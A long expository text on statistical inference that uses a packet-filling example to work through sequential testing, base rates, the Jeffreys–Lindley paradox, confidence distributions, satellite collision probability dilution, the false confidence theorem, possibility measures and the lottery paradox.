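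Positively biased relevant subsets, where coverage is above the stated level, do less harm. *Negatively Biased Relevant Subsets Induced by the Most-Powerful One-Sided Upper Confidence Limits* (2011) reports that several statisticians came to think it about right to require that a method have no negatively biased relevant subsets. Stricter requirements would exclude many otherwise reasonable methods.

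New information from outside the data can also change the coverage rate that applies to an interval. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, a researcher with ten observations has an average of 0.25 and a sample standard deviation of 0.21. Student's *t* method, which estimates the standard deviation from the sample, gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. She then learns from a reliable source that the true standard deviation is 0.15. The method still has 95% coverage over all samples, but among samples from this population with a standard deviation of 0.21, about 99.8% of the intervals contain the mean. If the true standard deviation were 0.42, only about 74% would. Since she knows it is 0.15, she can replace her interval with a narrower one, from 0.16 to 0.34, that has 95% coverage.

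A researcher can report the overall rate as long as she says that it is an average over samples of different quality. That rate may be all that matters to a factory that uses both instruments every day and pays the same for every mistake. The argument for conditioning is stronger for a single scientific conclusion. Intervals with 95% coverage in every subset also have 95% coverage overall, so the scientist keeps the long-run guarantee and only loses some power or gets longer intervals. Choosing the subsets is a harder problem. Lehmann, in a 1993 passage that a reader quotes under Mayo's article, gave this choice priority over power, but called the lack of clear principles for making it a fundamental gap in the theory.

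### Repeated looks at the data

How a researcher collects the data can also change the error rate. Suppose the manager weighs her packets in five batches of five. After each batch, she tests the null hypothesis of 500 g on all the packets so far, and rejects it if their average is more than 1.96 standard errors from 500 g. She stops as soon as she can reject.

Each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection by itself, but she gets five chances. With two looks, the probability of at least one false rejection is the sum of the two 5% chances minus the 1.7% chance that both looks lead to rejection, which is 8.3%. The looks overlap because the later ones include the earlier packets, so the total grows more slowly than it would for five separate samples (about 23%):

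| Number of equally spaced looks | Probability of a false rejection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |

If she kept weighing and testing indefinitely, she would eventually reject every true null hypothesis.

Suppose she stops after the third batch, when the average of 15 packets is 505.1 g and the p-value is 0.048. A colleague who sees only these figures will accept the verdict at the 5% level. If he learns that she planned up to five looks, he should withdraw it, even though the data are the same. The manager could have avoided this by deciding on five looks in advance and rejecting only at a p-value below about 0.016, which keeps the overall rate of false rejections at 5%. Under that rule, a p-value of 0.048 would not have justified stopping the machine.

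She cannot avoid this problem by conditioning on having weighed 15 packets. The number of packets is not an ancillary statistic, because its distribution depends on the true mean. She tends to stop sooner if the machine is overfilling.

Some statisticians reject the adjustment because they accept the likelihood principle, under which the likelihood contains everything the data reveal about an unknown quantity. The likelihood of these 15 weights is the same however often the manager looked, and the principle makes error rates irrelevant once the data are in. Mayo notes that many people thought anyone who conditions on the choice of weighing machine must also accept the principle, but she has argued that this does not follow. If she is right, a researcher can consistently condition on the weighing machine and still adjust for the number of looks.

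The manager can also use the likelihood ratio to control her error rate. If the mean is 500 g, the probability that the ratio of the likelihood at 505 g to the likelihood at 500 g ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many times she looks. She may therefore check the ratio after every packet and stop the machine when it reaches 20. For the 15 packets, the ratio is only about 7. After 25 packets, she would need an average of about 504.9 g to stop, compared with 503.29 g in her original test.

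## Turning a verdict or an interval into a probability

After the manager rejects 500 g, the factory's owner asks her how probable it is that the machine is overfilling. She cannot answer from the test alone, because she also needs a prior probability of overfilling, which is often called a base rate when it comes from records of similar cases.

### Adding a base rate

Suppose the maintenance records show that 10% of machines like hers overfill by 5 g and that the other 90% have a mean of exactly 500 g. Out of 1,000 such machines, 100 overfill, and she will stop about 80 of them because her test has a power of 0.80. She will also stop 45 of the 900 that work properly. That makes 125 stopped machines, of which 80 overfill:

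$$P(\text{overfilling} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.80}{0.1 \times 0.80 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.08}{0.125} = 0.64$$

So 36% of the machines she stops are working properly (45 of 125), although she stops only 5% of the machines that work properly (45 of 900). The probability that a stopped machine is overfilling also depends heavily on the base rate: it is 0.64 here, but would be 0.94 if half of all machines overfilled and 0.14 if only 1% did.

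This calculation uses only the fact that she rejected. She also knows that the average was 504 g, which has a likelihood ratio of about 6.5 in favor of overfilling. The prior odds of overfilling are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 6.5 to 9. That is a probability of 0.42, so the machine she stopped is probably working properly.

| What she uses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the machine overfills |
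|---|---|---|
| Only the verdict "rejected" | 16 | 0.64 |
| An average of 503.3 g | 2.7 | 0.23 |
| An average of 504 g | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| An average of 505 g | 23 | 0.72 |
| An average of 510 g | about 12,000 | over 0.99 |

The 0.64 is an average over all the results that lead to rejection, including results such as 510 g that leave almost no doubt. She should give the owner 0.42, because it uses more of the evidence. Someone who reads only "rejected at the 5% level" in her report cannot work out 0.42 and has to settle for 0.64, which is too high for this machine and would be far too low for one that averaged 510 g.

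When the average falls between 503.29 g and about 504.26 g, she rejects the null hypothesis even though it is still more probable than the alternative. This happens because she chose the cut-off without using the base rate. If she wants to stop a machine only when it is more likely than not to be overfilling, she can raise the cut-off to 504.26 g.

The probability also depends on which explanations she considers. Suppose that 5% of the time the machine is fine but the scales read 5 g high, which would produce the same weights as a machine that overfills by 5 g. With prior probabilities of 0.10 for overfilling, 0.05 for faulty scales and 0.85 for neither, an average of 504 g gives overfilling a posterior probability of 0.36 and faulty scales 0.18. Overfilling is still twice as probable as faulty scales, as it was before she weighed anything. If two theories make the evidence equally probable,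 no amount of that evidence can change which of them a Bayesian prefers. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, recall that the philosopher Karl Popper found this "shattering". The manager can tell the two explanations apart by testing the scales with a known weight, but the equivalent experiment for theories of gravity may take years to arrange.

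### A significant result that favours the null hypothesis

So far the manager has assumed that a machine either works properly or overfills by exactly 5 g. Allowing any amount would be more realistic. Suppose she gives a prior probability of one half to a mean of exactly 500 g and spreads the other half over a normal curve around 500 g with a standard deviation of 5 g. Underfilling is now possible too, so the matching test rejects in both directions.

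Now suppose that the average comes out exactly two standard errors above 500 g, so that the two-sided p-value is 0.046. To find the posterior probability, she needs the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are under the null hypothesis than under the alternative. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, gives it as

$$B = \sqrt{1+k}\;\exp\left(-\frac{z^2}{2}\cdot\frac{k}{1+k}\right), \qquad k = \frac{n\tau^2}{\sigma^2}$$

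Here *z* is the number of standard errors between the average and 500 g, σ is the standard deviation of a single packet (10 g), and τ is the standard deviation of the prior under the alternative (5 g). Because she gave the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of the null hypothesis is *B*/(1 + *B*).

| Packets | Average | Two-sided p-value | Bayes factor | Probability that the mean is exactly 500 g |
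|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 504 g | 0.046 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 2,500 | 500.4 g | 0.046 | 3.4 | 0.77 |
| 250,000 | 500.04 g | 0.046 | 34 | 0.97 |

At the 5% level, she rejects the null hypothesis in all three rows, including the last, where she gives it a probability of 0.97.

An average of 500.04 g from 250,000 packets is improbable under either hypothesis. If the mean is exactly 500 g, about 6% of samples have an average between 500.03 g and 500.05 g. Under the alternative, the mean could be almost anywhere from 490 g to 510 g, and only about 0.16% of samples have an average between 500.03 g and 500.05 g. The test measures only how badly the data fit a mean of 500 g, while the Bayes factor compares that with how badly they fit the alternative.

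Harold Jeffreys described this conflict in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957 by calling it a paradox. *History and nature of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox* (Wagenmakers and Ly, 2022) reports that Jeffreys thought it a mistake to reject at a fixed number of standard errors, because the evidence for an exact null hypothesis grows with the square root of the sample size. But he did not expect much practical difference. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (Cousins, 2013) quotes his advice that anyone who finds such a case in a very large sample should suspect that the observations are not independent.

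#### How much of the conflict is real

The table does not follow one machine as the manager weighs more packets. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that *z* cannot stay at 2 forever if the null hypothesis is false. If the true mean is 500.04 g, 25 million packets will give a *z* of about 20, and the Bayes factor will overwhelmingly favour the alternative.

Also, probably no filling machine has a mean of *exactly* 500 g. According to Cousins, this does not matter as long as the prior probability sits in a band much narrower than the standard error. For 250,000 packets the standard error is 0.02 g, and no manager believes that a machine is that exact. If the manager instead spreads the first half of her prior over a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 g, she ends up about 91% sure that the mean is *close* to 500 g, which is compatible with rejecting exactly 500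 g.

Cousins thinks physicists differ because they often believe a null hypothesis to a precision far finer than their instruments can measure. When two teams at CERN announced the discovery of what proved to be the Higgs boson in 2012, their results were about five standard errors from what they would expect without the particle. At five standard errors, the Bayes factor favours the null only if the prior under the alternative is more than about 270,000 times as wide as the standard error, compared with about seven times at two standard errors. A strict threshold therefore avoids most of these reversals, although Cousins finds cases in particle physics where even four standard errors would not prevent one.

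Bayesian conclusions also depend on the width of the prior. Lovric proves that for any result more than one standard error from the null value, the Bayes factor switches from favouring the alternative to favouring the null at exactly one prior width. With 25 packets averaging 504 g, that width is a standard deviation of about 14 g. Someone who chose 5 g gives the null a probability of 0.32, while a colleague who knows less about filling machines and chose 20 g gives it 0.58. More data do not remove this dependence, although they usually do when a Bayesian estimates a quantity. In a large sample, doubling the width roughly doubles the Bayes factor in favour of the null. If the width is infinite, the Bayes factor favours the null whatever the data are, so *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats the conflict as a warning against using such priors in tests. *Objective Bayesian approach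 to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) constructs priors that stop the Bayes factor from depending on the sample size. A manager who chose 5 g from experience with filling machines has no reason to switch to these priors.

If half the prior is on exactly 500 g and the rest follows a normal curve centred there, Lovric's formula gives the null hypothesis a probability of at least 0.31 when *z* is 2, whatever the width of the curve. Reading the corresponding p-value of 0.046 as a probability of about 5% for the null therefore understates that probability by a factor of at least six.

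### Whether an observed interval has a probability

The manager's 95% interval from 25 packets runs from 500.08 g to 507.92 g. If all means were equally probable beforehand (a flat prior), the posterior probability that the mean lies between these limits would be exactly 0.95. If she puts half her prior probability on exactly 500 g, which is just outside the limits, the posterior probability is about 0.65. For the 250,000 packets, the 95% interval runs from 500.001 g to 500.079 g, and with the same prior the posterior probability that the mean lies inside it is about 0.03.

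Neyman avoided these difficulties by refusing to assign any probability to confidence limits once they were computed. In February 2026 Scott Lee of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published two papers arguing against this refusal.

In the first, Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, imagines a doctor whose patient tests positive for flu. As in the virus example, she uses the test's accuracy and the local rate of flu to calculate an 81% probability that the patient has it. The patient already has flu or doesn't, just as an interval already contains the true value or doesn't, but that wouldn't stop any doctor from using the 81%.

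Neyman would have used it too, because he accepted posterior probabilities in cases like this one, where the patient comes from a population with a known rate of flu. The example shows that an event can have a probability between 0 and 1 after it has happened, as long as nobody knows the outcome, but it doesn't show that the probability for the manager's interval is 95%. The doctor's 81% takes the test result into account, and to do the same with the average of 504 g, the manager would need to know how common the various means are.

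Lee's more mathematical argument is that the model contains probabilities at several levels of information. Before we take the data into account, an interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. Given both the data and the true value, the probability is 0 or 1. Lee sees no reason to insist on the second probability when nobody knows the true value. He adds that if the data can take only finitely many values, a long series of experiments will produce the same limits repeatedly, and under the model each of those experiments had a 95% probability in advance of producing an interval that contains the true value. That is correct, but if the true value stays the same, the intervals with these particular limits either all contain it or all miss it.

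#### The interval as a forecast

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, asks what number a person should report if someone is going to score her prediction that an interval contains the true value. A common score, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a low score is good. Someone who always asserts that the interval contains the value is in effect forecasting 1. With 95% intervals her average score is 0.05. If she forecasts 0.95 every time, it is

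$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.95)^2 + 0.05 \times (0 - 0.95)^2 = 0.0475$$

No other constant forecast does better. The improvement is small here, but on a logarithmic score, another common choice, a forecaster who gives a probability of 1 and is wrong suffers an infinite loss.

A forecaster can sometimes do better by letting the probability vary with the data. In the lost submersible example, the coverage depends on the distance between the bubbles, and Lee found that forecasts based on that distance reduced the average score from 0.25 to about 0.12. He allows such adjustments only if the coverage at a given distance is the same wherever the submersible is. When the data have no such feature, as in the packet example, he recommends staying with 95%.

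Lee also describes a game in which a street performer writes down a secret amount of money and hides three ranges under cups, only one of which contains the amount. The player picks a cup, the performer removes a losing cup from the other two, and the player may switch. Switching wins two times in three. If the player switches and then sees that her new cup covers $30 to $50 and her old one $10 to $29, Lee holds that her chance of having won is still two in three, even though the secret amount is a fixed number. He argues that a follower of Neyman would have no reason to switch, because each range either contains the amount or doesn't.

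Neyman can answer that his theory is about choosing rules, and "always switch" is a rule that wins two times in three. The chance stays at two in three only because the player knows nothing about the secret amounts. If she knew that the performer usually writes down something near $20, seeing the two ranges would make her wish she had kept her first cup.

The manager can be in that position. If half of all machines have a mean of exactly 500 g and the rest follow the normal curve, 95% of all her intervals will be correct, but only about 65% of the intervals from averages of 504 g will be. She should forecast 0.65 for these, and Lee's method does not produce that number. Lee's 95% is a reasonable default for someone who knows only how the interval was made, but the manager cannot freely combine it with other things she knows.

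### Confidence distributions

Some statisticians go further and use a confidence distribution to attach a number to every range of values. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (*Confidence in confidence distributions!*, 2020) explain that it looks like a posterior distribution but has to meet a frequency requirement. It is a curve *C*, computed from the data, that rises from 0 to 1 across the possible values of the parameter. Over repeated samples, the curve's height at the true value has to be uniformly distributed, so that it is below 0.05 in 5% of samples, below 0.5 in half of them, and so on.

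For the packets, the curve is

$$C(m) = P\left(Z \le \frac{m - 504}{2}\right)$$

where *Z* is the same normal variable as in the severity calculation. All the manager's earlier results are on this curve. The curve reaches 0.025 at 500.08 g and 0.975 at 507.92 g, which are the limits of her 95% interval. Her confidence that the mean is at most 500 g is 0.023, the p-value of her original test. Her confidence that the mean is above 501 g is 0.93, the same as Mayo and Spanos's severity for that claim.

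This curve is also exactly the posterior distribution she would get from a flat prior. In such a simple problem, a frequentist and a Bayesian with a flat prior report the same numbers and disagree only about what the numbers mean. Their numbers differ when the question is about a quantity computed from several others.

### Two satellites

The standard example comes from satellite collision monitoring. Suppose two satellites are about to pass each other. An operator measures how far apart they will be in each of two directions in the plane of closest approach, with independent normal errors of 10 m. The satellites collide if the true distance is less than 1 m.

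With a flat prior, the posterior distribution for the true separation is a bell-shaped hill around the measured separation, 10 m wide in each direction. The probability of a collision is the part of the hill above a circle of radius 1 m around zero. It is highest when the measured separation is exactly zero:

$$P(\text{collision}) = 1 - e^{-1^2/(2 \times 10^2)} \approx 0.005$$

The operator can therefore never give a collision a probability above 0.5%, so even if the satellites are heading straight for each other, she will always be at least 99.5% sure that they will miss.

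Worse data make her more confident that they will miss:

| Measurement error | Highest possible posterior probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 86% |
| 1 m | 39% |
| 10 m | 0.5% |
| 100 m | 0.005% |

Engineers call this probability dilution. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, a paper from NASA's collision-risk programme, Hejduk, Snow and Newman describe the collision probability as widely accepted but warn that it can create a false sense of safety. Cunen and colleagues note that experienced analysts treat a high probability as an alarm but do not treat a low one as a guarantee of safety. *Space Oddity?*, a statistical analysis of the same problem, finds that the usual estimate of the probability can be badly biased.

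The 95% confidence region for the separation is a disc of radius 24.5 m around the measured point. The operator rules out a collision if no point of the disc is within 1 m of zero, which happens when the measured distance is more than 25.5 m. The disc contains the true separation 95% of the time, so if the satellites are on a collision course, she will wrongly rule it out at most 5% of the time, however poor the measurements are. But she will also fail to rule out a collision for many satellites that will miss each other by 10 or 20 m.

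#### Confidence in the distance

Cunen and colleagues build a confidence distribution for the distance itself. The confidence that the true distance is at most *d* is the probability of measuring a distance at least as large as the one observed, if the true distance were *d*. In their example, the measured distance is 5, the error is 2.5 and a collision means a true distance below 2. The confidence in a collision is 0.22, while the Bayesian probability is just under 0.05. They also simulated satellites that only just collide, with a true distance of 1.99. The Bayesian probability of a miss rose as the error grew, but the confidence in a miss exceeded 0.95 in only 5% of the data sets at every level of error.

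They warn that we cannot get this curve by combining the confidence distributions for the two directions. If we treat those distributions as probabilities and integrate over the circle, we get the diluted Bayesian answer again. We have to derive the curve from the distribution of the measured distance instead. So we cannot use the rules of probability to turn confidence about some quantities into confidence about another, and someone who has only the published curves for the two directions cannot compute the confidence for the distance.

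The result is also strange as a degree of belief. Suppose the error is 10 m and the measured distance is 10 m. The confidence in a collision is about 0.61, and nearly all of it is assigned to a distance of *exactly* zero. Nobody should bet at those odds that the centres of two satellites will coincide. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) argues that this point mass at zero prevents dilution, and treats confidence as an extended kind of likelihood instead of a probability. Read this way, 0.61 means that the data fit a collision well, much as a p-value of 0.61 would.

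### The false confidence theorem

Balch, Martin and Ferson showed in 2019 that the satellites are one case of a general problem. *Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) restates their theorem, which covers any method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution for an unknown quantity, whether or not it uses Bayes's theorem. For any probability below 1 and any frequency below 100%, say 0.99 and 99%, there is a statement about the quantity, and a true value that makes the statement false, for which the method gives the statement a probability above 0.99 in more than 99% of samples.

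The proof is short, and *An exposition of the false confidence theorem* (2018) illustrates the idea with a normal mean. A smooth distribution can put only a little probability inside a small enough neighbourhood of the true value, so it gives a probability near 1 to the false statement that the value lies outside that neighbourhood. With 25 packets and a flat prior, the manager will give a probability of at least 0.996 to the statement that the mean is not between 499.99 g and 500.01 g, whatever she observes, even if the mean is exactly 500 g.

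The theorem seems trivial in this example, since nobody cares about a band 0.02 g wide. Martin replies that small hypotheses can be true, and that the size of a hypothesis should not determine how reliable our conclusions about it are. The satellite example supports him, because a collision is a small hypothesis that people care about a great deal. Still, the theorem proves only that afflicted statements exist, without identifying them, and the manager's flat-prior probability that the mean is above 500 g is well behaved. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (Martin, 2024) partly answers the question in its title but does not give a complete list.

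### Possibility instead of probability

Martin gives up the rule that the probabilities of separate alternatives add up. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that false confidence can't be removed entirely without doing so. He starts from the p-value for each possible value of the unknown quantity, which in the packet example is the two-sided p-value for each mean. He then gives every claim a *possibility*, which is the highest p-value among the values that would make it true, and a *necessity*, which is 1 minus the possibility that it is false.

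For an average of 504 g from 25 packets, the numbers are:

| Claim about the mean | Flat-prior probability | Necessity | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 500 g | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Between 499 g and 501 g | 0.06 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Between 503 g and 505 g | 0.38 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Not between 503.99 g and 504.01 g | 0.996 | 0 | 0.996 |

A possibility near 0 is a reason to reject a claim, and a necessity near 1 is a reason to assert it. The last row shows how the method avoids false confidence. The claim covers almost every mean, so its probability is close to 1, but it leaves out the means that fit the data best, so its necessity is 0. Martin and colleagues warn more generally that joining many hypotheses with "or", each merely compatible with the data, can produce a high combined probability even though the data favour none of them. Necessity does not accumulate in this way.

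The method guarantees that in at least 95% of samples, no false claim about the mean receives a necessity of 0.95 or more. This holds for all such claims at once, so the manager can choose her claims after seeing the data. When the satellites' measured distance is 10 m, the flat-prior probability of a safe pass is 99.7%, but its necessity is only about 0.33. At 30 m, the necessity is about 0.985, so the operator can assert that the satellites will miss.

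The drawback is that many claims get an uninformative answer. "The mean is above 504 g" has a necessity of 0 and a possibility of 1, and so does its denial. Someone who wants to weigh the consequences of a decision by their probabilities has only a range of probabilities to use. Martin's basic method also ignores base rates, so the manager who knows that 10% of machines overfill couldn't use that knowledge, although extensions exist for people with partial prior information.

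Two papers from June 2026 try to make the method more usable. Many possibility measures meet the guarantee in the same problem, and some carry almost no information, so Raner (2026), in *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models*, compares them by their worst-case expected loss. In one important case, this amounts to comparing the average size of their confidence sets at all levels. For a normal mean, the two-sided p-values above achieve the smallest worst-case expected loss.

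Martin (2026), in *No-prior Bayes reIMagined*, concedes that statisticians are unlikely to abandon probability soon, so he looks for an ordinary probability distribution that stays within the limits set by the possibilities and gives the confidence sets exactly the right probabilities. For the packets, this is again the normal curve around 504 g. But the false confidence theorem applies to it, as to any ordinary probability distribution, and the manager would again be 99.6% sure that the mean is not between 503.99 g and 504.01 g.

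### Bayesian replies

Many Bayesians do not accept that the satellite case reveals a fault. In the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, one commenter compares the theorem to drawing a tiny circle around a bullet hole. Before the shot, anyone would rightly have given a probability near 1 to the bullet landing outside that circle. Similarly, a person who knows almost nothing about where two satellites are *should* think a collision improbable, because few pairs of satellites collide. To predict rare events, she needs better evidence.

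This reply is strong when the prior describes real frequencies. If the true separations of passing satellites are spread evenly over the area, then about 0.3% of passes with a measured distance of 10 m end in a collision, as the operator calculated. *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian--frequentist via media* (2023), which otherwise defends Martin's approach, agrees that there is no false confidence when the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. The dispute is about priors that people adopt because they have no information. A flat prior of that kind assumes that collisions are very rare, and the operator may have no evidence for this.

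A Bayesian can also point out that nobody has to wait for a probability of 50% before acting. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 times as much as a manoeuvre to avoid it. The operator should then move the satellite whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%, which with an error of 10 m means whenever the measured distance is below about 18 m. If the separations are evenly spread, the average results for each pair of satellites on a collision course are as follows, with one manoeuvre as the unit of cost:

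| Rule | Manoeuvres | Collisions missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Move if the posterior probability is above 0.1% | 320 | 20% | 520 |
| Move unless the 95% region rules out a collision | 650 | 4% | 690 |

The Bayesian rule has the lowest expected loss, although it fails to prevent five times as many collisions as the rule based on the region. With an error of 100 m, the posterior probability of a collision never reaches 0.1%, so the Bayesian operator never moves a satellite and prevents no collisions. The rule based on the 95% region still fails to prevent at most 5% of them, but it requires about 60,000 manoeuvres for each pair on a collision course. If the separations are evenly spread, doing nothing until better tracking data arrive has a lower expected loss. If someone may be steering one satellite towards the other, the assumption of an even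 spread is wrong, and an operator who relies on it will remain almost certain until the impact that the satellites will miss each other.

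## Joining verdicts on different hypotheses

Most studies reach several verdicts, and readers tend to accept them all as true. Each verdict has its own error rate, but the rate at which at least one of them is wrong can be much higher. Philosophers know this problem from the lottery paradox.

### The lottery paradox

Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. *A Review of the Lottery Paradox* presents it with 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Suppose a person accepts any statement with a probability above 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so for each ticket, she accepts that it will lose. If she may join the statements she accepts, she must also accept that all 1,000 tickets will lose, although she knows that one will win.

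According to Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, the contradiction comes from three principles that look harmless separately:

- A person may believe a statement if its probability is above some threshold close to 1. (Philosophers call this the Lockean thesis.)
- Whoever may accept A and may accept B may accept "A and B". This is the conjunction rule.
- Nobody may believe an explicit contradiction.

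A higher threshold doesn't help, because *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) shows that for any threshold, a large enough lottery causes the same trouble. At 0.9999, 20,000 tickets are enough. Another option is to believe only what is certain and wait for the draw. Makinson (2012), in *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, recounts Kyburg's reply that people who lived by this standard would have almost no beliefs about the world.

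The probability that all the tickets lose falls with each ticket added. For tickets 1 to 9 it is 0.991, which is still above the threshold. With a tenth ticket it is exactly 0.99, so the joint statement no longer qualifies.

### Twenty intervals

Suppose the manager now has 20 machines. She weighs 25 packets from each and computes a 95% interval for each mean, and the errors are independent. The probability that all 20 intervals contain the true means is

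$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

On average, one of the 20 intervals is wrong. The manager can assert any one of them with an error rate of 5%, but if she asserts that all 20 are correct, she will be wrong 64% of the time.

She is more like the author in Makinson's preface paradox (1965) than like the lottery player, because she doesn't know that one of her statements is false. The author believes every statement in his book but admits in the preface that some errors must remain. Makinson thought the author was rational, even though his beliefs cannot all be true.

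*Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that joining statements that are certain adds no uncertainty, while joining uncertain ones generally does. It also mentions the birthday problem, which shows how quickly the uncertainty can grow. Any two people have different birthdays with a probability of about 99.7%, but a group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and the probability that every pair has different birthdays is only 49%.

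### How error rates add up

Take two verdicts, A and B, each with an error rate of 5%. "A and B" is false if either of them is false, so its error rate is the sum of the two rates minus the overlap, as it was for the manager's repeated looks at her data:

$$P(\text{A or B false}) = P(\text{A false}) + P(\text{B false}) - P(\text{both false})$$

The result depends on how often the two errors occur together:

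| Relation between the two errors | Error rate of "A and B" |
|---|---|
| They always occur together | 0.05 |
| They are independent | 0.0975 |
| They never occur together | 0.10 |

The case in the last row can occur in practice. From an average of 504 g, the manager can compute a 95% lower limit of 500.71 g and a 95% upper limit of 507.29 g for the mean. The lower limit is wrong when the sample average is much too high, and the upper limit is wrong when the sample average is much too low. These cannot both happen in the same sample, so the two 5% error rates add, and the statement "the mean is between 500.71 g and 507.29 g" has an error rate of exactly 10%.

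For any number of verdicts, the joint error rate is at most the sum of the separate rates, however the errors are related. Makinson traces the idea back to George Boole's work in 1854. Adams and Levine, in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, state it for every valid deduction: the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that the premises are false. If the deduction needs every premise, this maximum can actually occur. For 95% intervals, the figures are:

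| Number of intervals | All correct if the errors are independent | Lowest possible value under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.25% | 90% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

In the lottery, the error rate of the joint conclusion equals the sum of the individual error rates. Each of the 1,000 statements has an error rate of 0.001, and no two can be false together, so the joint error rate is 1.

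#### Conclusions that can survive a few errors

Adams and Levine also looked at conclusions that don't need every premise. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 who describe themselves as Democrats. It would be unsafe to conclude that exactly 629 of the 1,000 are Democrats, because this relies on every answer being true. It seems much safer to conclude that at least 600 are.

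Suppose each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. The conclusion "at least 600" fails only if at least 30 of the 629 answers are wrong. On average, about 6.3 are wrong, so the chance that 30 or more are wrong is at most 6.3/30, or 21%, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the chance is less than one in a billion. That much lower figure depends on independence, which would fail if, say, one careless interviewer had made half of the calls.

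The manager can likewise weaken her claim about the 20 machines to "at least 17 of these intervals are correct." This is true 98% of the time if the errors are independent, and at least 75% of the time even if they are not. But she can no longer say which intervals are correct, and she would need to know that to reset particular machines.

### Chaining default rules

Wheeler adds up the error bounds of his default rules and describes this as assuming the worst case, in which the errors are independent. That description is mistaken, but his bounds still hold. The sum is an upper bound on the probability of at least one error however the errors depend on each other, and independent errors give a slightly lower probability.

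He illustrates the method with four rules, each with an error bound of 0.01. We can think of A and B as two findings about a patient and of C as a diagnosis:

- Conclude A, unless you know that it is false.
- Conclude B, unless you know that it is false.
- From A, conclude C, unless you know that B or C is false.
- From A and B, conclude that C is false, unless you know that C is true.

Suppose a doctor tolerates a total error of 0.02. She can conclude A and B at 0.01 each, and "A and B" at 0.02. She can also conclude C at 0.02, from A and the third rule. To conclude that C is false, she would need A, B and the fourth rule, for a total of 0.03, which exceeds her limit. Her conclusions are therefore consistent, and they include C.

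If the doctor tolerates 0.03, she can use any of the four rules, but not all of them together, because the last two contradict each other. She can build one set of conclusions that contains C and another that contains its denial. Wheeler accepts only what appears in every such set, so she may assert A, B and "A and B", but neither C nor its denial.

She therefore asserts C under the strict standard and withdraws it under the looser one. The strict standard excludes the argument against C because that argument is one step longer, even though it takes both findings into account and the argument for C uses only one. This gives her no better reason to believe C. An error bound on each conclusion doesn't prevent this problem.

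The error rates Wheeler assigns can also be higher than necessary. He lists "A and C" only at 0.03, apparently because he adds 0.01 for A to 0.02 for C. But the 0.02 for C already includes the possible error in A, and "A and C" depends on just two rules, so 0.02 is enough. For conclusions that exceed the bound, he suggests repeating the tests at stricter levels or looking for dependence between the errors that would bring the joint rate below the sum of the individual rates.

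### When "A and B" needs no correction

Sometimes a researcher can assert "A and B" without increasing her error rate. In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980, published as a journal article in 1982), Berger considered a buyer who needs upholstery fabric to be strong, colourfast and fire-resistant. The null hypothesis is that the fabric fails at least one of these standards. The buyer tests each standard separately at the 5% level and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test.

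If the fabric is unacceptable, it fails at least one standard, say fire resistance. The buyer can then accept it only if the fire test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time.

The proof makes no assumption about dependence and works for any number of standards. This is useful because the measurements can be of very different kinds. The American specification that Berger cites has nine standards, including a breaking strength of 50 pounds and resistance to 15,000 cycles of abrasion, and he thought a realistic joint model for all of them would be very difficult to find. The error rate is close to 5% when the fabric only just fails one standard and easily meets the others. If it only just fails two, and the tests are independent, the rate is 0.25%.

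The manager asserts all 20 intervals whatever the data are, so any of them may be wrong, whereas the buyer makes a claim only if every test succeeds. If the fabric is strong and colourfast but burns easily, her only possible mistake is to conclude that it doesn't burn easily.

However, she will often turn down good fabric. If each test has a power of 0.80 and the tests are independent, a fabric that meets all nine standards passes all nine tests only 13% of the time. Berger reports that under certain conditions no other test does better, at least among those that never turn down a fabric because it scored higher.

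#### Choosing the hypotheses afterwards

The buyer fixed her claim before she saw the data. Now suppose a researcher runs independent tests on 20 dyes, none of which improves the fabric. If she had planned the claim "dyes 4 and 11 both work", she would assert it falsely only 0.25% of the time. But if she claims that whichever dyes pass all work, she will make a false claim 64% of the time, and 26% of the time that claim will cover at least two dyes.

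The buyer also loses her guarantee if she plans to assert "strong and fire-resistant" when both tests succeed, or just one of these properties when only its test succeeds. If the tests are independent, she will then make a false claim up to 9.75% of the time for a fabric that only just fails both standards.

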